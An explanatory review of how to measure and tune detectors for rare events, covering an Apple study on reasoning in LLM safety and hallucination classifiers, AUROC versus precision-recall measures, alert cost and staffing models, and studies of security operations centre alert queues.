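*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested whether language models classify better if they write out their reasoning first. In one task, models judged whether a user's prompt or an AI's reply was unsafe. In the other, they checked an answer for hallucinations, meaning claims that a supplied document didn't support.

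The researchers ran each model twice on the same items, once with reasoning before the verdict and once without. As the score they used the probability that the model gave to the verdict "unsafe" (or "fail", in the hallucination task). They tested general language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, models designed for reasoning, and models that developers had trained further for one of the tasks. Two of the trained models gave these results, averaged over nine safety benchmarks and six hallucination datasets:

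| | Safety model, with reasoning | Safety model, without | Hallucination model (Lynx-8B), with reasoning | Hallucination model, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.6% | 76.9% | 83.0% | 71.9% |
| AUROC | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.876 | 0.843 |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 13.8% | 40.0% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Recall at 5% FPR | 46.0% | 62.6% | 60.5% | 59.0% |

The safety model had higher accuracy with reasoning but higher AUROC and recall at 1% without it, so choosing by AUROC would have been right. The same method would have failed for the hallucination model, because reasoning raised AUROC but lowered recall at 1%. Even within a single dataset, HaluEval, AUROC was practically equal at 0.900 with and without reasoning, but recall at 1% was 43.5% with it and 55.6% without.

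Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to reasoning, which tends to push a model's scores closer to certainty even when its verdict is wrong. The estimated probability that one harmless prompt was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. Once many false alarms have scores as high as the correct detections, no threshold can separate them.

Asking models to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100 worked worse than using probabilities taken directly from the model. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the stated confidence of the reasoning model QwQ-32B gave an average recall of 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it, while its probabilities gave 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with it. The researchers attribute the failure to models stating only a few different values. If 5% of harmless items share the highest score, a detector can keep its false-positive rate to 1% only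 by flagging nothing.

With probability scores, recall at 1% was lower with reasoning in every average the researchers report, by about 1 to 26 percentage points. Results on individual datasets varied more. On CovidQA, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall from 26.6% to 70.6%. Averaging the scores produced with and without reasoning raised it further, to 79.2%, and the researchers recommend this combination. On the safety benchmarks, though, averaging did slightly worse than omitting reasoning for two of the five general models.

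The averages may also be better than a deployed detector could achieve, because the researchers measured recall at a 1% false-positive rate separately on each dataset, which in effect gave each dataset its own threshold. A 1% false-positive rate is also high when attacks are rare. At the example's prevalence, the safety model without reasoning would catch 40 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The experiment is good evidence that accuracy can hide a large loss of recall, but it doesn't show how these models would compare at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000.

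### The dispute over precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and it depends on prevalence because precision does. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The relationship between Precision-Recall and ROC curves*, argued that it is more informative than a ROC curve when one class is much rarer than the other. They also proved that if one detector's curve is at least as high as another's everywhere on either plot, the same is true on the other plot. The two plots can therefore lead to different choices of detector only if the curves cross.

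Davis and Goadrich warn against drawing straight lines between points on a precision-recall plot. The narrow detector, for example, has a precision of 37.5% at 60% recall and 0.01% at 100% recall. To reach 80% recall, the operator would have to catch half of the remaining attacks, which would mean flagging about half of all harmless sessions. Precision would then be 0.016%, whereas a straight line between the two points would put it at about 19%.

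Saito and Rehmsmeier also favour precision-recall plots, mainly because people misread ROC curves. One of their simulated classifiers finds half of the positives at a false-positive rate of 16%. With 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, about 75% of its positive predictions are correct. With 10,000 negatives, about 25% are correct, but the ROC curve looks the same. They also compared programs that search for microRNA genes, on data where 0.8% of the candidates were real. The program with the highest AUROC (0.886) had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.054. Another program had an AUROC of 0.772 but nearly twice the precision-recall area (0.106).

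This area, or AUPRC, is the average precision over all attacks, taking each attack's score in turn as the threshold. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the prevalence. McDermott and colleagues express it as:

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all items scoring above t]

McDermott and colleagues dispute the common claim that AUPRC is generally better than AUROC for comparing models when one class is rare, though they don't object to the curves themselves. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that make the claim. Of these, 167 cite nothing for it, and 135 of the others cite only papers that don't make it. The most frequent citation is to Davis and Goadrich, who recommended the precision-recall curve but not the area under it.

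McDermott and colleagues base their main argument on a comparison of the two formulas. AUPRC divides each false-positive rate by the share of items above the threshold. That share is small near the top of the ranking, so mistakes there count for more. If a harmless item ranks just above an attack, swapping them raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking but raises AUPRC more near the top. They conclude that the choice of measure should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the positives are. They recommend AUPRC when false positives matter more, as in choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests, and AUROC when missed cases matter more, as in early screening for cancer.

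This advice doesn't fit intrusion detection neatly, because a missed attack can do serious damage and false alarms use up scarce staff time. A low threshold prevents misses only if somebody can review the additional alerts. If staff can handle 100 false alarms a day, mistakes far down the ranking make no difference, and AUPRC is closer to what the operator needs because it emphasizes the top of the ranking.

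AUPRC is useful only when measured at a realistic prevalence. With one attack in 10,000 sessions, the narrow detector has an AUPRC of about 0.23 and the broad one about 0.03, which ranks them correctly for this operator. On a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless sessions, the ranking reverses, with AUPRCs of about 0.86 for the narrow detector and 0.95 for the broad one. An operator who already knows the tolerable false-positive rate can compare recall at that rate and doesn't need either area.

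McDermott and colleagues also object to using AUPRC for detectors that serve several groups. They prove that, under certain conditions, the correction that raises AUPRC most is in the group where positives are more common. A security company that used AUPRC to tune one detector for many customers might therefore improve it mainly for those that attackers target most. The proof assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities for the group where positives are less common. On four real datasets unrelated to security, the effect was clearer when prevalence differed more between groups, and the results were mixed when it differed little.

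### Correcting precision to a reference prevalence

Because precision changes with prevalence, an operator who sees it fall from one month to the next can't tell whether the detector got worse or attacks became rarer. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, had this problem with fraud detection at the payments company Worldline. Their solution is to calculate what precision would be at a fixed reference prevalence, π₀:

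calibrated precision = TP / (TP + c × FP), where c = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

The factor c scales the number of false positives to the reference prevalence. On a balanced test with 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless items, the detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate produces 900 true positives and 50 false positives. For a reference prevalence of 0.1%, c is 999, so the 50 false positives count as 49,950 and precision falls to 1.8%. This is Bayes' theorem applied to counts, and it makes the same assumption that the detector's true- and false-positive rates stay constant.

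Applying the same correction at every threshold gives calibrated AUPRC, also called calibrated average precision. With a reference prevalence of 1 in 10,000, it would lower the narrow detector's score on the balanced test from 0.86 to 0.23 and the broad detector's from 0.95 to 0.03. Siblini and colleagues checked the formula on credit card data in which 0.17% of payments were fraudulent. Their results closely matched the average of 1,000 runs in which they randomly removed items to reach the reference prevalence.

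Siblini and colleagues advise setting a calibrated measure's reference prevalence close to the real prevalence. They base this on a comparison of how different measures ranked 30 models on each of 614 datasets, most of them roughly balanced. Over all the datasets, even the least correlated pair of measures had an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 means identical rankings. But on the four datasets with less than 1% positives, different measures often ranked different models first. Calibrated measures with a reference prevalence of 50% gave rankings on those four that were closer to AUROC's than to those of the original precision-based measures.

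They suggest using the historical average prevalence as the reference when monitoring a detector over time, and the lowest prevalence the operator expects, which gives the worst case, when deciding whether to deploy one. A supplier and a customer could also agree on a reference in advance, so that a month with little fraud wouldn't put the supplier in breach of contract. Choosing a reference doesn't make a small test more precise. With a reference of 1 in 10,000, each false positive in a balanced test counts 9,999 times, so a few chance errors can change the result greatly.

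### Intrusion detection capability

Gu and colleagues (2006), in *Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability*, proposed a single measure based on information theory. It compares the uncertainty about whether an item is an attack before and after the detector has given its output:

C_ID = I(X; Y) / H(X)

X is whether the item is an attack, and Y is whether the detector raises an alert. The entropy H(X) = −π log₂ π − (1 − π) log₂(1 − π) is the initial uncertainty about X in bits. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average amount by which the detector's output reduces that uncertainty. The ratio I(X; Y)/H(X) ranges from 0, when the output is unrelated to attacks, to 1, when the output is always enough to tell whether the item is an attack.

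In the million-session example, the initial uncertainty is about 0.00147 bits per session. The detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate removes about 0.00055 bits, so its C_ID is 0.37. On a balanced test its C_ID would be 0.72, so the measure depends on prevalence. A detector that never alerts has a C_ID of 0. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the narrow detector has a C_ID of 0.46 and the broad one 0.05.

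Gu and colleagues intended C_ID for choosing a threshold as well as for comparing detectors. An operator would pick the threshold with the highest C_ID, without having to estimate how much harm each kind of error does. This is convenient when the harm is unknown, but the chosen threshold may be impractical. For the broad detector, C_ID is highest at a false-positive rate of about 3%, where the detector would catch about 67 attacks and raise 30,000 false alarms a day. The formula doesn't include how many alerts staff can review, and a number of bits is hard to convert into hours of work.

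### False alarms per day

The workload is easiest to see from a plain count:

false alarms per day = FPR × (1 − π) × items per day

The number of false alarms hardly depends on prevalence when attacks are rare. If attacks rose from 1 in 10,000 sessions to 1 in 100, the number of false alarms would fall by only 1%. It depends much more on the volume of traffic and the unit of analysis, so a supplier's count from one customer's network is of little use to another customer unless the supplier also reports how many items were classified and of what type.

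A manager can compare the count directly with the number of alerts the team can handle. But an average can hide spikes, such as a night with hundreds of alarms on a system that usually produces ten.

The number of false alarms means little without recall at the same threshold, because a detector that never alerts has no false alarms. A manager can use a result such as "detects 60% of attacks at 100 false alarms a day" to choose a detector, and anyone who can estimate the number of attacks per day can work out the detector's precision.

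## How review costs and limited staff set the alert threshold

To choose a threshold, an operator has to decide how many extra false alarms one more detected attack is worth. One method is to assign a cost to each outcome and choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost. Another is to start from the number of alerts the staff can read. The two methods can give very different thresholds for the same detector.

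### The expected cost of an alert

Three costs matter when an alert arrives. Ignoring a real attack costs L, the loss that a timely response would have averted. Reviewing an alert costs c, mostly an analyst's time. Responding to a harmless event as if it were an attack costs W, for example when the team disconnects a machine people need. Let p be the probability that the alert is real, and assume for now that reviewers never make mistakes.

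| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Ignore the alert | p × L |
| Review it and respond only if it is real | c |
| Respond at once without a review | (1 − p) × W |

An alert therefore deserves a review, rather than no action, when:

p × L > c

If a review costs $15 and catching an attack averts a loss of $50,000, reviewing an alert is worthwhile once the probability that it is a real attack exceeds 0.03%. If responding to a false alarm costs $200, responding immediately becomes cheaper than reviewing first once that probability exceeds 92.5%. Between these two values, an analyst should review the alert.

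The detector in the million-session example has a precision of 0.9%, about 30 times the break-even value. Reviewing its 10,089 daily alerts would cost about $151,000 and avert $4.5 million in losses. This result is hard to reconcile with Axelsson's view that about half of all alerts should be real. Unlike his requirement, the break-even rule assumes that analysts read the ten-thousandth alert as carefully as the first. It also assumes that there are enough analysts to read them all.

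### Where to stop lowering the threshold

The rule applies to each alert separately. A detector with an average precision of 0.9% may have some alerts that are almost certainly real and many that are hardly worth reading. To find the best threshold, an operator can write the expected cost per item as:

expected cost = π × (1 − TPR) × L + c × [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

The first term is the loss from missed attacks and the second is the cost of reviewing alerts. Lowering the threshold a little reduces the total as long as:

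increase in TPR / increase in FPR > (1 − π) / π × c / (L − c)

With the example's figures, the right-hand side is 3.0, so the operator should keep lowering the threshold as long as each additional percentage point of false positives adds at least three percentage points of recall. For the broad detector from the comparison of performance measures, which gives somewhat higher scores to attacks of every kind, the operator should stop at a false-positive rate of 5.1%. The detector would then catch 76 of the 100 attacks and raise about 51,000 alerts a day.

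### Ten analysts

If a review takes 15 minutes, one analyst can handle 32 alerts in an eight-hour day. Reviewing the example's 10,089 alerts in one day would take about 315 analysts, and the broad detector's 51,000 would take nearly 1,600.

Suppose the service has ten analysts, who can read 320 alerts a day. If they picked 320 of the 10,089 alerts at random, they would find about three attacks. For them to read every alert and catch all 90 detectable attacks, the detector could raise at most 230 false alarms. That is a false-positive rate of about 2.3 in 10,000, and the current rate is 43 times higher. Raising the alert threshold enough to reach the lower rate would normally miss some of the 90 attacks, so the operator would probably need a better detector to catch them all.

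If 90 of 320 alerts were real, precision would be 28%. A single review pays for its $15 of analyst time at a precision of just 0.03%, but this team needs a far higher precision because reading one alert means leaving another unread. The broad detector's 320 highest-scoring alerts contain about 14 attacks. The lowest-scoring of these alerts has a 1.9% chance of being real, so reading it averts an expected loss of about $950. An analyst who reads a different alert instead gives up that benefit, which makes the effective cost of a review about $950.

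On the same figures, an eleventh analyst would catch about 0.6 more attacks a day, averting roughly $30,000 in losses for $480 of work. A company that believed these figures would keep hiring. But in the short run the number of analysts is fixed, so the operator should choose the threshold that fills their time with the alerts with the highest expected loss.

Cárdenas and colleagues suggest that operators who get more false alarms than they can handle assign a higher cost to each one, which raises the alert threshold. In their example, which uses a detector from the DARPA evaluation, a missed attack initially costs about 59 times as much as a false alarm. At the prevalence in that evaluation, raising the false-positive rate by 0.01 percentage points is then worthwhile only if recall rises by at least 2.6 points. If a miss costs only ten times as much as a false alarm, recall must rise by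 at least 15 points. If operators keep raising the cost of a false alarm, the best setting is eventually never to alert. Cárdenas and colleagues conclude that the organisation then has to hire more operators or buy a better detector.

### The time alerts spend waiting

Ten analysts can't keep up with 320 alerts a day if the alerts arrive at irregular times, because an analyst who has nothing to read at ten o'clock can't use that time for alerts that arrive at noon. The simplest model of this problem, which queueing theorists call M/M/1, has a single reviewer. Alerts arrive independently at random, and review times vary according to an exponential distribution. With λ arrivals an hour and capacity for μ reviews an hour, the average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review is:

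mean time in system = 1 / (μ − λ)

One analyst who can complete four reviews an hour gets these results:

| Alerts an hour | Share of time the analyst is busy | Mean time in system |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30 minutes |
| 3 | 75% | 1 hour |
| 3.6 | 90% | 2.5 hours |
| 3.9 | 97.5% | 10 hours |
| 4 | 100% | grows without limit |

Sharing one queue shortens the mean time considerably. If ten such analysts work at once, each taking the next waiting alert, the mean time is about 25 minutes at 36 alerts an hour and 70 minutes at 39. At 40 an hour, or 320 in eight hours, the queue again grows without limit. A team that wants to be busy only 90% of the time can take 288 alerts a day. To catch the same 90 attacks within that limit, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 2.0 in 10,000, rather than 2.3.

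Delay also reduces the value of each review, since an intruder can do more damage in ten hours than in two. Suppose the loss an analyst can avert halves every five hours. For the single analyst, the average review then averts 74% as much loss as an immediate review would when 3.6 alerts arrive an hour, but only 42% as much when 3.9 arrive. Even if the additional alerts are as likely to be real as the others, the analyst averts about 39% less loss in total by accepting 8% more alerts, so the operator would do better with a higher threshold.

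Real queues can be worse than in this model because alerts often come in bursts, which an attacker can cause deliberately. In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, Lee, Fan and colleagues describe how an attacker can flood a detector with malicious traffic until it can no longer track everything, then carry out the intended intrusion. They add that an overloaded response team may have to raise its thresholds and so ignore real attacks.

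### Decision analysis

In the decision analysis of Ulvila and Gaffney, the operator may disregard the detector. After an alarm or the absence of one, the operator chooses whichever action has the lower expected cost:

expected cost = min{C × (1 − TPR) × π, (1 − FPR) × (1 − π)} + min{C × TPR × π, FPR × (1 − π)}

C is the cost of failing to respond to an intrusion, divided by the cost of responding to a false alarm. The first pair of terms covers sessions without an alarm, and the second covers sessions with one. Within each pair, the left term is the expected cost of doing nothing, and the right term is the expected cost of responding.

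If C is 500, as in their DARPA example, the operator should ignore every alarm when fewer than about one session in 15 million is an intrusion. If more than 0.71% are intrusions, it is cheaper to respond to every session, even those without an alarm. The detector is useful only between these limits, but the upper limit is about 100,000 times the lower one, so the operator needs only a rough estimate of prevalence to know that alarms are worth responding to.

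They also examine two detectors working together. At the evaluation's prevalence, a single detector's expected cost per session is 0.009 times the cost of a false alarm. Adding a second detector that is worse at every setting, and responding when either raises an alarm, lowers this figure to about 0.005. The calculation assumes that the two detectors err independently. Detectors that look for similar signs would tend to miss the same attacks, so the gain would be smaller.

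With the settings that Ulvila and Gaffney recommend, the combination would also give analysts more false alarms to review, raising the total in the evaluation's 660,000 sessions from about 99 to about 495. Expected cost would fall by almost half, but the formula doesn't limit alarms to the number staff can answer. Their model also treats detection as either early enough to prevent all damage or useless, so it cannot represent the effect of alarms waiting in a queue.

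### Attacks that do different amounts of damage

A single value for L treats a password guess and the takeover of a server as equally harmful. Lee and colleagues assign a damage cost and a response cost to each type of attack. They use relative points, so only the proportions matter:

| Attack | Damage cost | Response cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining full administrator control | 100 | 40 to 60 |
| Gaining an ordinary user's access from outside | 50 | 20 to 40 |
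| Making a service unavailable | 30 | 10 to 15 |
| Scanning the network for information | 2 | 5 to 7 |

They multiply an attack's base damage by the importance of its target, which is 5 for a firewall and 2 for a Unix workstation. Making a machine unavailable has a base damage of 30 points, so it does 150 points of damage to a firewall and 60 to a workstation. Their system responds only if the suspected attack would cost more in damage than responding to it would. Otherwise it just logs the event.

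Lee and colleagues tested the rule on data from the DARPA evaluation. The total cost would have been 38,256 points with no detection, and 24,046 with perfect detection and a response only where it was worthwhile. Their best system achieved 95.8% of the possible reduction with the rule, but 78.5% when it responded to every attack it detected. A version that misclassified 0.122% of connections had a slightly lower total cost than one that misclassified 0.085%, because some errors add much more to the total than others.

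The researchers also accounted for the computation needed to examine traffic. Their system first applied rules that used easily available features, such as the type of service, and computed more demanding features only if those rules weren't accurate enough. This reduced the average computation per connection by as much as 79%.

The response rule leaves out the probability that the alarm is real. An attempt to gain administrator control from a local account has a damage cost of 100 and a response cost of 40, so the system would always respond. If only 0.9% of such alarms were real, the expected damage would be 0.9 points, far below the response cost. The rule worked in the test because the system made few mistakes there. The researchers also treat each stage of an attack separately, so ignoring network scans appears to reduce total cost, even though a scan can be the first sign of an intrusion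 that goes on to do 100 points of damage.

### Cost curves

Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, proposed a graph that shows which classifier is cheapest across all combinations of prevalence and cost. The horizontal axis combines the two into one number between 0 and 1:

x = π × cost of a miss / [π × cost of a miss + (1 − π) × cost of a false alarm]

The vertical axis is the expected cost as a share of what it would be if the classifier got every item wrong:

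normalised expected cost = (1 − TPR) × x + FPR × (1 − x)

Each threshold gives a straight line from the false-positive rate at x = 0 to the share of attacks missed at x = 1. A detector's cost curve follows the lowest of its lines at each x. Two more lines represent never alerting and always alerting. A detector is worth using only where its curve is below both.

With a loss of $50,000 per attack and a review cost of $15, the example service is at x = 0.25. At that point, the detector that catches 90% of attacks with a 1% false-positive rate has a normalised cost of 0.03, compared with 0.25 for never alerting. The detector is cheaper than both never alerting and alerting on every session for any loss between about $1,700 and $1.5 million per attack. Above $1.5 million, reviewing all million sessions would be cheaper if there were enough analysts to do it.

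Cost curves also show where one detector becomes better than another. The narrow detector from the earlier comparison recognises only one family of attacks but ranks these very high. Its cost curve crosses the broad detector's at a loss of about $49,000 per attack, and below that value the narrow detector is cheaper. At $50,000 their normalised costs are almost equal (0.100 and 0.099), but the narrow detector raises 160 alerts a day and the broad one about 51,000. With only ten analysts, the narrow detector is clearly better, because they would catch 60 attacks with it and 14 with the broad one.

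Drummond and Holte also found that researchers can easily overlook the trivial policies. They roughly repeated part of a published experiment comparing ways of making classifiers sensitive to costs. At two of the four cost ratios, 5 to 1 and 10 to 1, putting every item in the same class would have had a lower cost than using the classifiers they tested. Readers can't see this in a results table that lists only the competing classifiers.

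### Waiting for more evidence

An operator can also wait after an alert to see whether the same user triggers others. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is an attacker and that the example's detector scores each session separately, with the same error rates. The probability that a user is an attacker would then be 0.9% after one alert in one session, about 45% after two in two sessions, and nearly 99% after three in three. This assumes that a harmless user's false alarms are independent. An administrator whose job involves unusual commands may trigger an alert every day, so repeated alerts can be much weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

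Requiring two alerts from two sessions also has drawbacks. It lowers the detection rate from 90% to 81% and gives the attacker more time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats the choice of when to act on a signal as a dynamic programming problem, in which each decision takes later ones into account, and derives the optimal waiting time. Because that policy is often difficult to implement, the article also derives a simpler, short-sighted one. In simulations, the simpler policy behaved similarly and did better than several commonly used rules, including "m-strike" policies, which act after a fixed number of signals. *The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) extends the analysis to operators who can also change the detector's settings.

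Waiting can be worthwhile even when detectors are perfect. In the three-state, three-action model in *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025), responding in the middle stages of an intrusion is sometimes worse in the long run than resetting the system occasionally. Which is better depends on how the attack develops and how well the responses work, because the defender must weigh the continuing expense of responses against the risk of a security failure.

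### Reviewers who make mistakes

The review rule changes if analysts can be wrong. Let s be the share of real alerts that a reviewer recognises, and w the share of false alerts that the reviewer mistakes for attacks. Reviewing is then better than ignoring when:

p × s × L > c + (1 − p) × w × W

If s is 90%, w is 2% and a wrong response costs $200, the break-even probability rises from 0.03% to 0.04%. If a wrong response costs $5,000 because it shuts down a system that earns money, the break-even probability is about 0.25%. With w at 2%, the example's 9,999 false alerts would lead to about 200 wrong responses a day. The formula's values for s and w are constant, but analysts may become less accurate as false alarms accumulate.

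In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) choose two thresholds for a fixed review budget. Software rejects items that score below the lower threshold and accepts those above the upper one, and people decide the rest. If reviewers are perfect and the probabilities are accurate, as Muric and Minton assume, the operator gets the most correct decisions by sending people the items with probabilities closest to 50%.

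An operator who cares about costs should send analysts the alerts for which ignoring the alert and responding automatically are equally expensive on average, because review is most valuable there. If a missed attack costs $50,000 and a wrong automatic response costs $200, these are the alerts whose probability p of being an attack is about 0.4%. Muric and Minton's main objective would also mislead a security team. It counts only true positives, so accepting everything automatically would maximize it. They mention alternatives that avoid this, including one that weights each kind of error by its cost.

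Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) account for both reviewer errors and unequal costs in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*. They prove that an operator with a budget of k reviews should choose the k cases with the highest expected saving, leaving out any where a review would cost more than it saves. Each additional review then saves no more than the one before.

A test of two review methods used predictions of whether a river would become dangerously warm for salmon. A missed warm day cost 100 units, a false alarm 3 and a review 1. One method used six kinds of information to estimate the chance that a prediction was wrong. The other, Chow's rule, sent low-confidence predictions to a reviewer. The first method ranked errors slightly better (AUROC 0.889 against 0.869), but it cost more (0.567 units a day against 0.416) and required reviews on 44% of days rather than 31%.

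Yu and colleagues attribute part of this to the low threshold for predictions that a day would be safe. Because a miss was so much worse than an unnecessary review, a review was worthwhile whenever the chance of an error exceeded 1%, and the method had only 1,195 examples to learn from when estimating such small risks. A security team with a break-even probability of 0.03% would have to estimate risks more than 30 times smaller. Choosing the highest-scoring alerts within a budget is easier because it only requires ranking the alerts correctly.

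Yu and colleagues also prove that sending a set of cases to a reviewer improves accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on those cases. This condition is too strict when attacks are rare. An analyst who is right about 95% of the example's alerts would be less accurate than someone who ignored them all, but could still prevent millions of dollars in losses.

### When nobody knows what an attack would cost

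All these calculations need an estimate of the loss from a missed attack, and few organisations have a good one. Ulvila and Gaffney note that companies are reluctant to share such figures, and suggest that an organisation combine published surveys with a careful analysis of its own systems. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) proposes expressing computing, labour and attack costs in dollars. Lee and colleagues, who preferred to express costs in relative points, cite earlier research on risk analysis which found that trying to quantify every factor is usually misleading.

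Cárdenas and colleagues show that an operator who avoids explicit costs by maximising intrusion detection capability, the measure based on information theory, still assigns costs without choosing them. The cost ratio of 59 that they first used in their analysis of overload is the one this measure implies for their detector at the DARPA prevalence.

A range of losses is more informative. For the broad detector, with 100 attacks in a million sessions and reviews at $15 each, the cheapest threshold changes as follows:

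| Loss averted per attack | Break-even probability | Best false-positive rate | Alerts a day | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 3% | 0.014% | 154 | 5 |
| $5,000 | 0.3% | 0.43% | 4,360 | 136 |
| $50,000 | 0.03% | 5.1% | 51,000 | 1,590 |
| $500,000 | 0.003% | 26% | 258,000 | 8,080 |

Without a limit on staff, a tenfold error in the estimated loss from an attack can change the number of alerts almost thirtyfold. If there are only ten analysts, however, the operator should have them read the 320 highest-scoring alerts, or slightly fewer to keep the queue short, whenever the loss exceeds about $790. The threshold is therefore the same whether an attack costs $5,000 or $500,000.

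Uncertainty about the loss per attack still matters when deciding how many analysts to hire. One way to check an assumed loss is to multiply it by the number of attacks. At $50,000 each, 100 attacks a day would cost $1.8 billion a year if nobody stopped them. Few organisations would find that total believable, so either most of the attacks must do far less harm or there must be far fewer of them. The average can also depend on rare disasters. If 99 attacks in 100 do no damage and the last costs $5 million, the average is $50,000, but an organisation could go through dozens of attacks without losing anything and so have no sign that the average is that high.

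Because prevalence is uncertain too, Cárdenas and colleagues propose comparing detectors by their highest expected cost. The operator sets limits on how often attackers might strike, how often they might evade detection and how many extra false alarms they might cause. The operator then chooses the detector with the lowest highest expected cost within those limits. In most practical cases, expected cost is highest when attacks are as frequent as the limits allow. The researchers acknowledge that estimating the limits on evasion and extra false alarms is not easy.

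## How security operations centres handle alert queues

The cost calculations assume that an analyst reads each alert once, separately from the others, and finds it to be real or false. In a real SOC, software groups, ranks or discards most alerts before anyone reads them, and a single attack can produce a thousand alerts or none. Analysts also use "false positive" in several senses, one of which applies to alerts that involve a real attacker.

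### One intrusion and its alerts

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a University of Illinois research centre with more than 17,000 users and a nine-person SOC. They reconstructed one intrusion from November 2021 almost minute by minute.

At 03:42 the attacker connected to a database on one of the centre's servers, using an account that had no password. No detection rule (a written condition that software checks against traffic or logs) covered this, so there was no alert. Two minutes later the attacker downloaded three files to the server and used it to scan 250 outside machines within five seconds. The scan matched a rule, and the centre's network monitor, Zeek, raised the first alert.

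Alerts from Zeek and other tools go to a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects them along with ordinary logs. Many SOCs enrich alerts by adding facts that an analyst would otherwise have to look up, such as what the machine is for and whether a recent check found weaknesses in it. The SIEM can also group related alerts. By 07:11 the intrusion had produced 1,101 alerts, 1,069 of them for the same kind of login attempt. Machines at the centre averaged 0.14 alerts in a four-hour period, so the total was a much clearer sign of trouble than any single alert.

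Larger SOCs divide the next steps among tiers. Tier 1 analysts, who are usually junior, dismiss alerts or escalate them. Tier 2 investigates the escalated alerts, and tier 3 does forensic work and searches for intruders that no rule has detected. At the research centre, an analyst recognised the attack at 07:11, nearly three and a half hours after the first alert, and cut the server off. An hour later the team confirmed that one of the downloaded files was malicious. The team did not have a copy of the server for forensic analysis until 23 December.

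The last step is giving feedback to whoever writes the rules. The SOC added a rule that automatically blocks the kind of login attempt the attacker had used, but only after the researchers' analysis prompted it to. Feedback is often worse elsewhere. For *Alert Alchemy*, Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 people who write or revise detection rules at nine organisations, and found hardly any process for learning from attacks that the rules had missed.

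The same attacker had scanned the research centre on five days during the previous month, raising five alerts that in hindsight were warnings. But the centre's automatic blocking system was handling about 5,800 alerts a day for similar scans, and nearly all led to nothing.

### Three kinds of "false positive"

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, mostly British and mostly in the security industry. The figure in the title is the estimate of one lead analyst, who told them, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives." One survey respondent put the share of real threats at 1 in 100 investigated alerts, and another put it at 50 in 200.

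An earlier interview study found that SOC staff did not consider false positives a serious problem, which is hard to reconcile with the 99% figure. Interviews by Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that people were talking about different things.

Rules sometimes raise alarms for harmless activity. One interviewee had a customer who sold a "drop table", apparently a fold-down side table. Every sale set off a database attack alarm, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data.

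In other cases the rule correctly detects something that the organisation has a legitimate reason for. Analysts call this a *benign trigger*. For example, a rule that reports outdated versions of Java may be right every time, but a company that depends on old software will see the alert constantly and do nothing about it.

Real attacks that could not succeed also trigger alerts. Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues (2025), in *Ruling the Unruly*, describe a rule that alerts when somebody requests the administrator page of ColdFusion, a product for running websites. At the SOC they studied, most of the unwanted alerts from this rule involved machines that did not run ColdFusion.

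| | Did the rule find what it was meant to find? | Was there an attacker? | Who can do something about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfire | No | No | The rule's author, by making the rule more precise |
| Benign trigger | Yes | No | The organisation, which knows what is normal on its own systems |
| Failed attack | Yes | Yes | The rule's author, by checking whether the attack worked, or the SOC, by blocking the source automatically |

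The line between misfires and benign triggers is blurry. The "drop table" rule matched exactly the words its author had given it, so a vendor could call the alert about a side table's sale a benign trigger. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% are benign triggers and that the figure is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the detection tools. That is plausible, but it relies on interviewees' accounts, and a tool that can't account for local circumstances still takes up the analyst's time.

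Recognising a benign trigger requires knowledge that analysts may not have. One interviewee's team saw a flood of unusual network traffic and eventually learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them. Analysts at outside security companies have a harder job, because customers decide how much to reveal about their networks. In one SOC that handled classified systems, analysts could not see the network diagrams they needed.

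### What the alerts were

Yang and colleagues put numbers on these categories. They had 115.6 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022, and for the last 578 days of that period they sorted all 14.4 million alerts by cause:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

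This measurement is the source of the 0.01% precision that Ndichu and colleagues cite in their survey. The figure depends heavily on what counts as a real attack. If failed attacks count too, the precision for the same alerts is at least 27%, more than 3,000 times higher.

The share of alerts that came from successful attacks also depends on a single night's database intrusion, which produced 1,101 of the 1,114 such alerts. The other two successful attacks in the period produced 13 between them. Without the database intrusion, fewer than one alert in a million would have come from a successful attack. It is more useful to describe the SOC's task as finding three attacks in 578 days.

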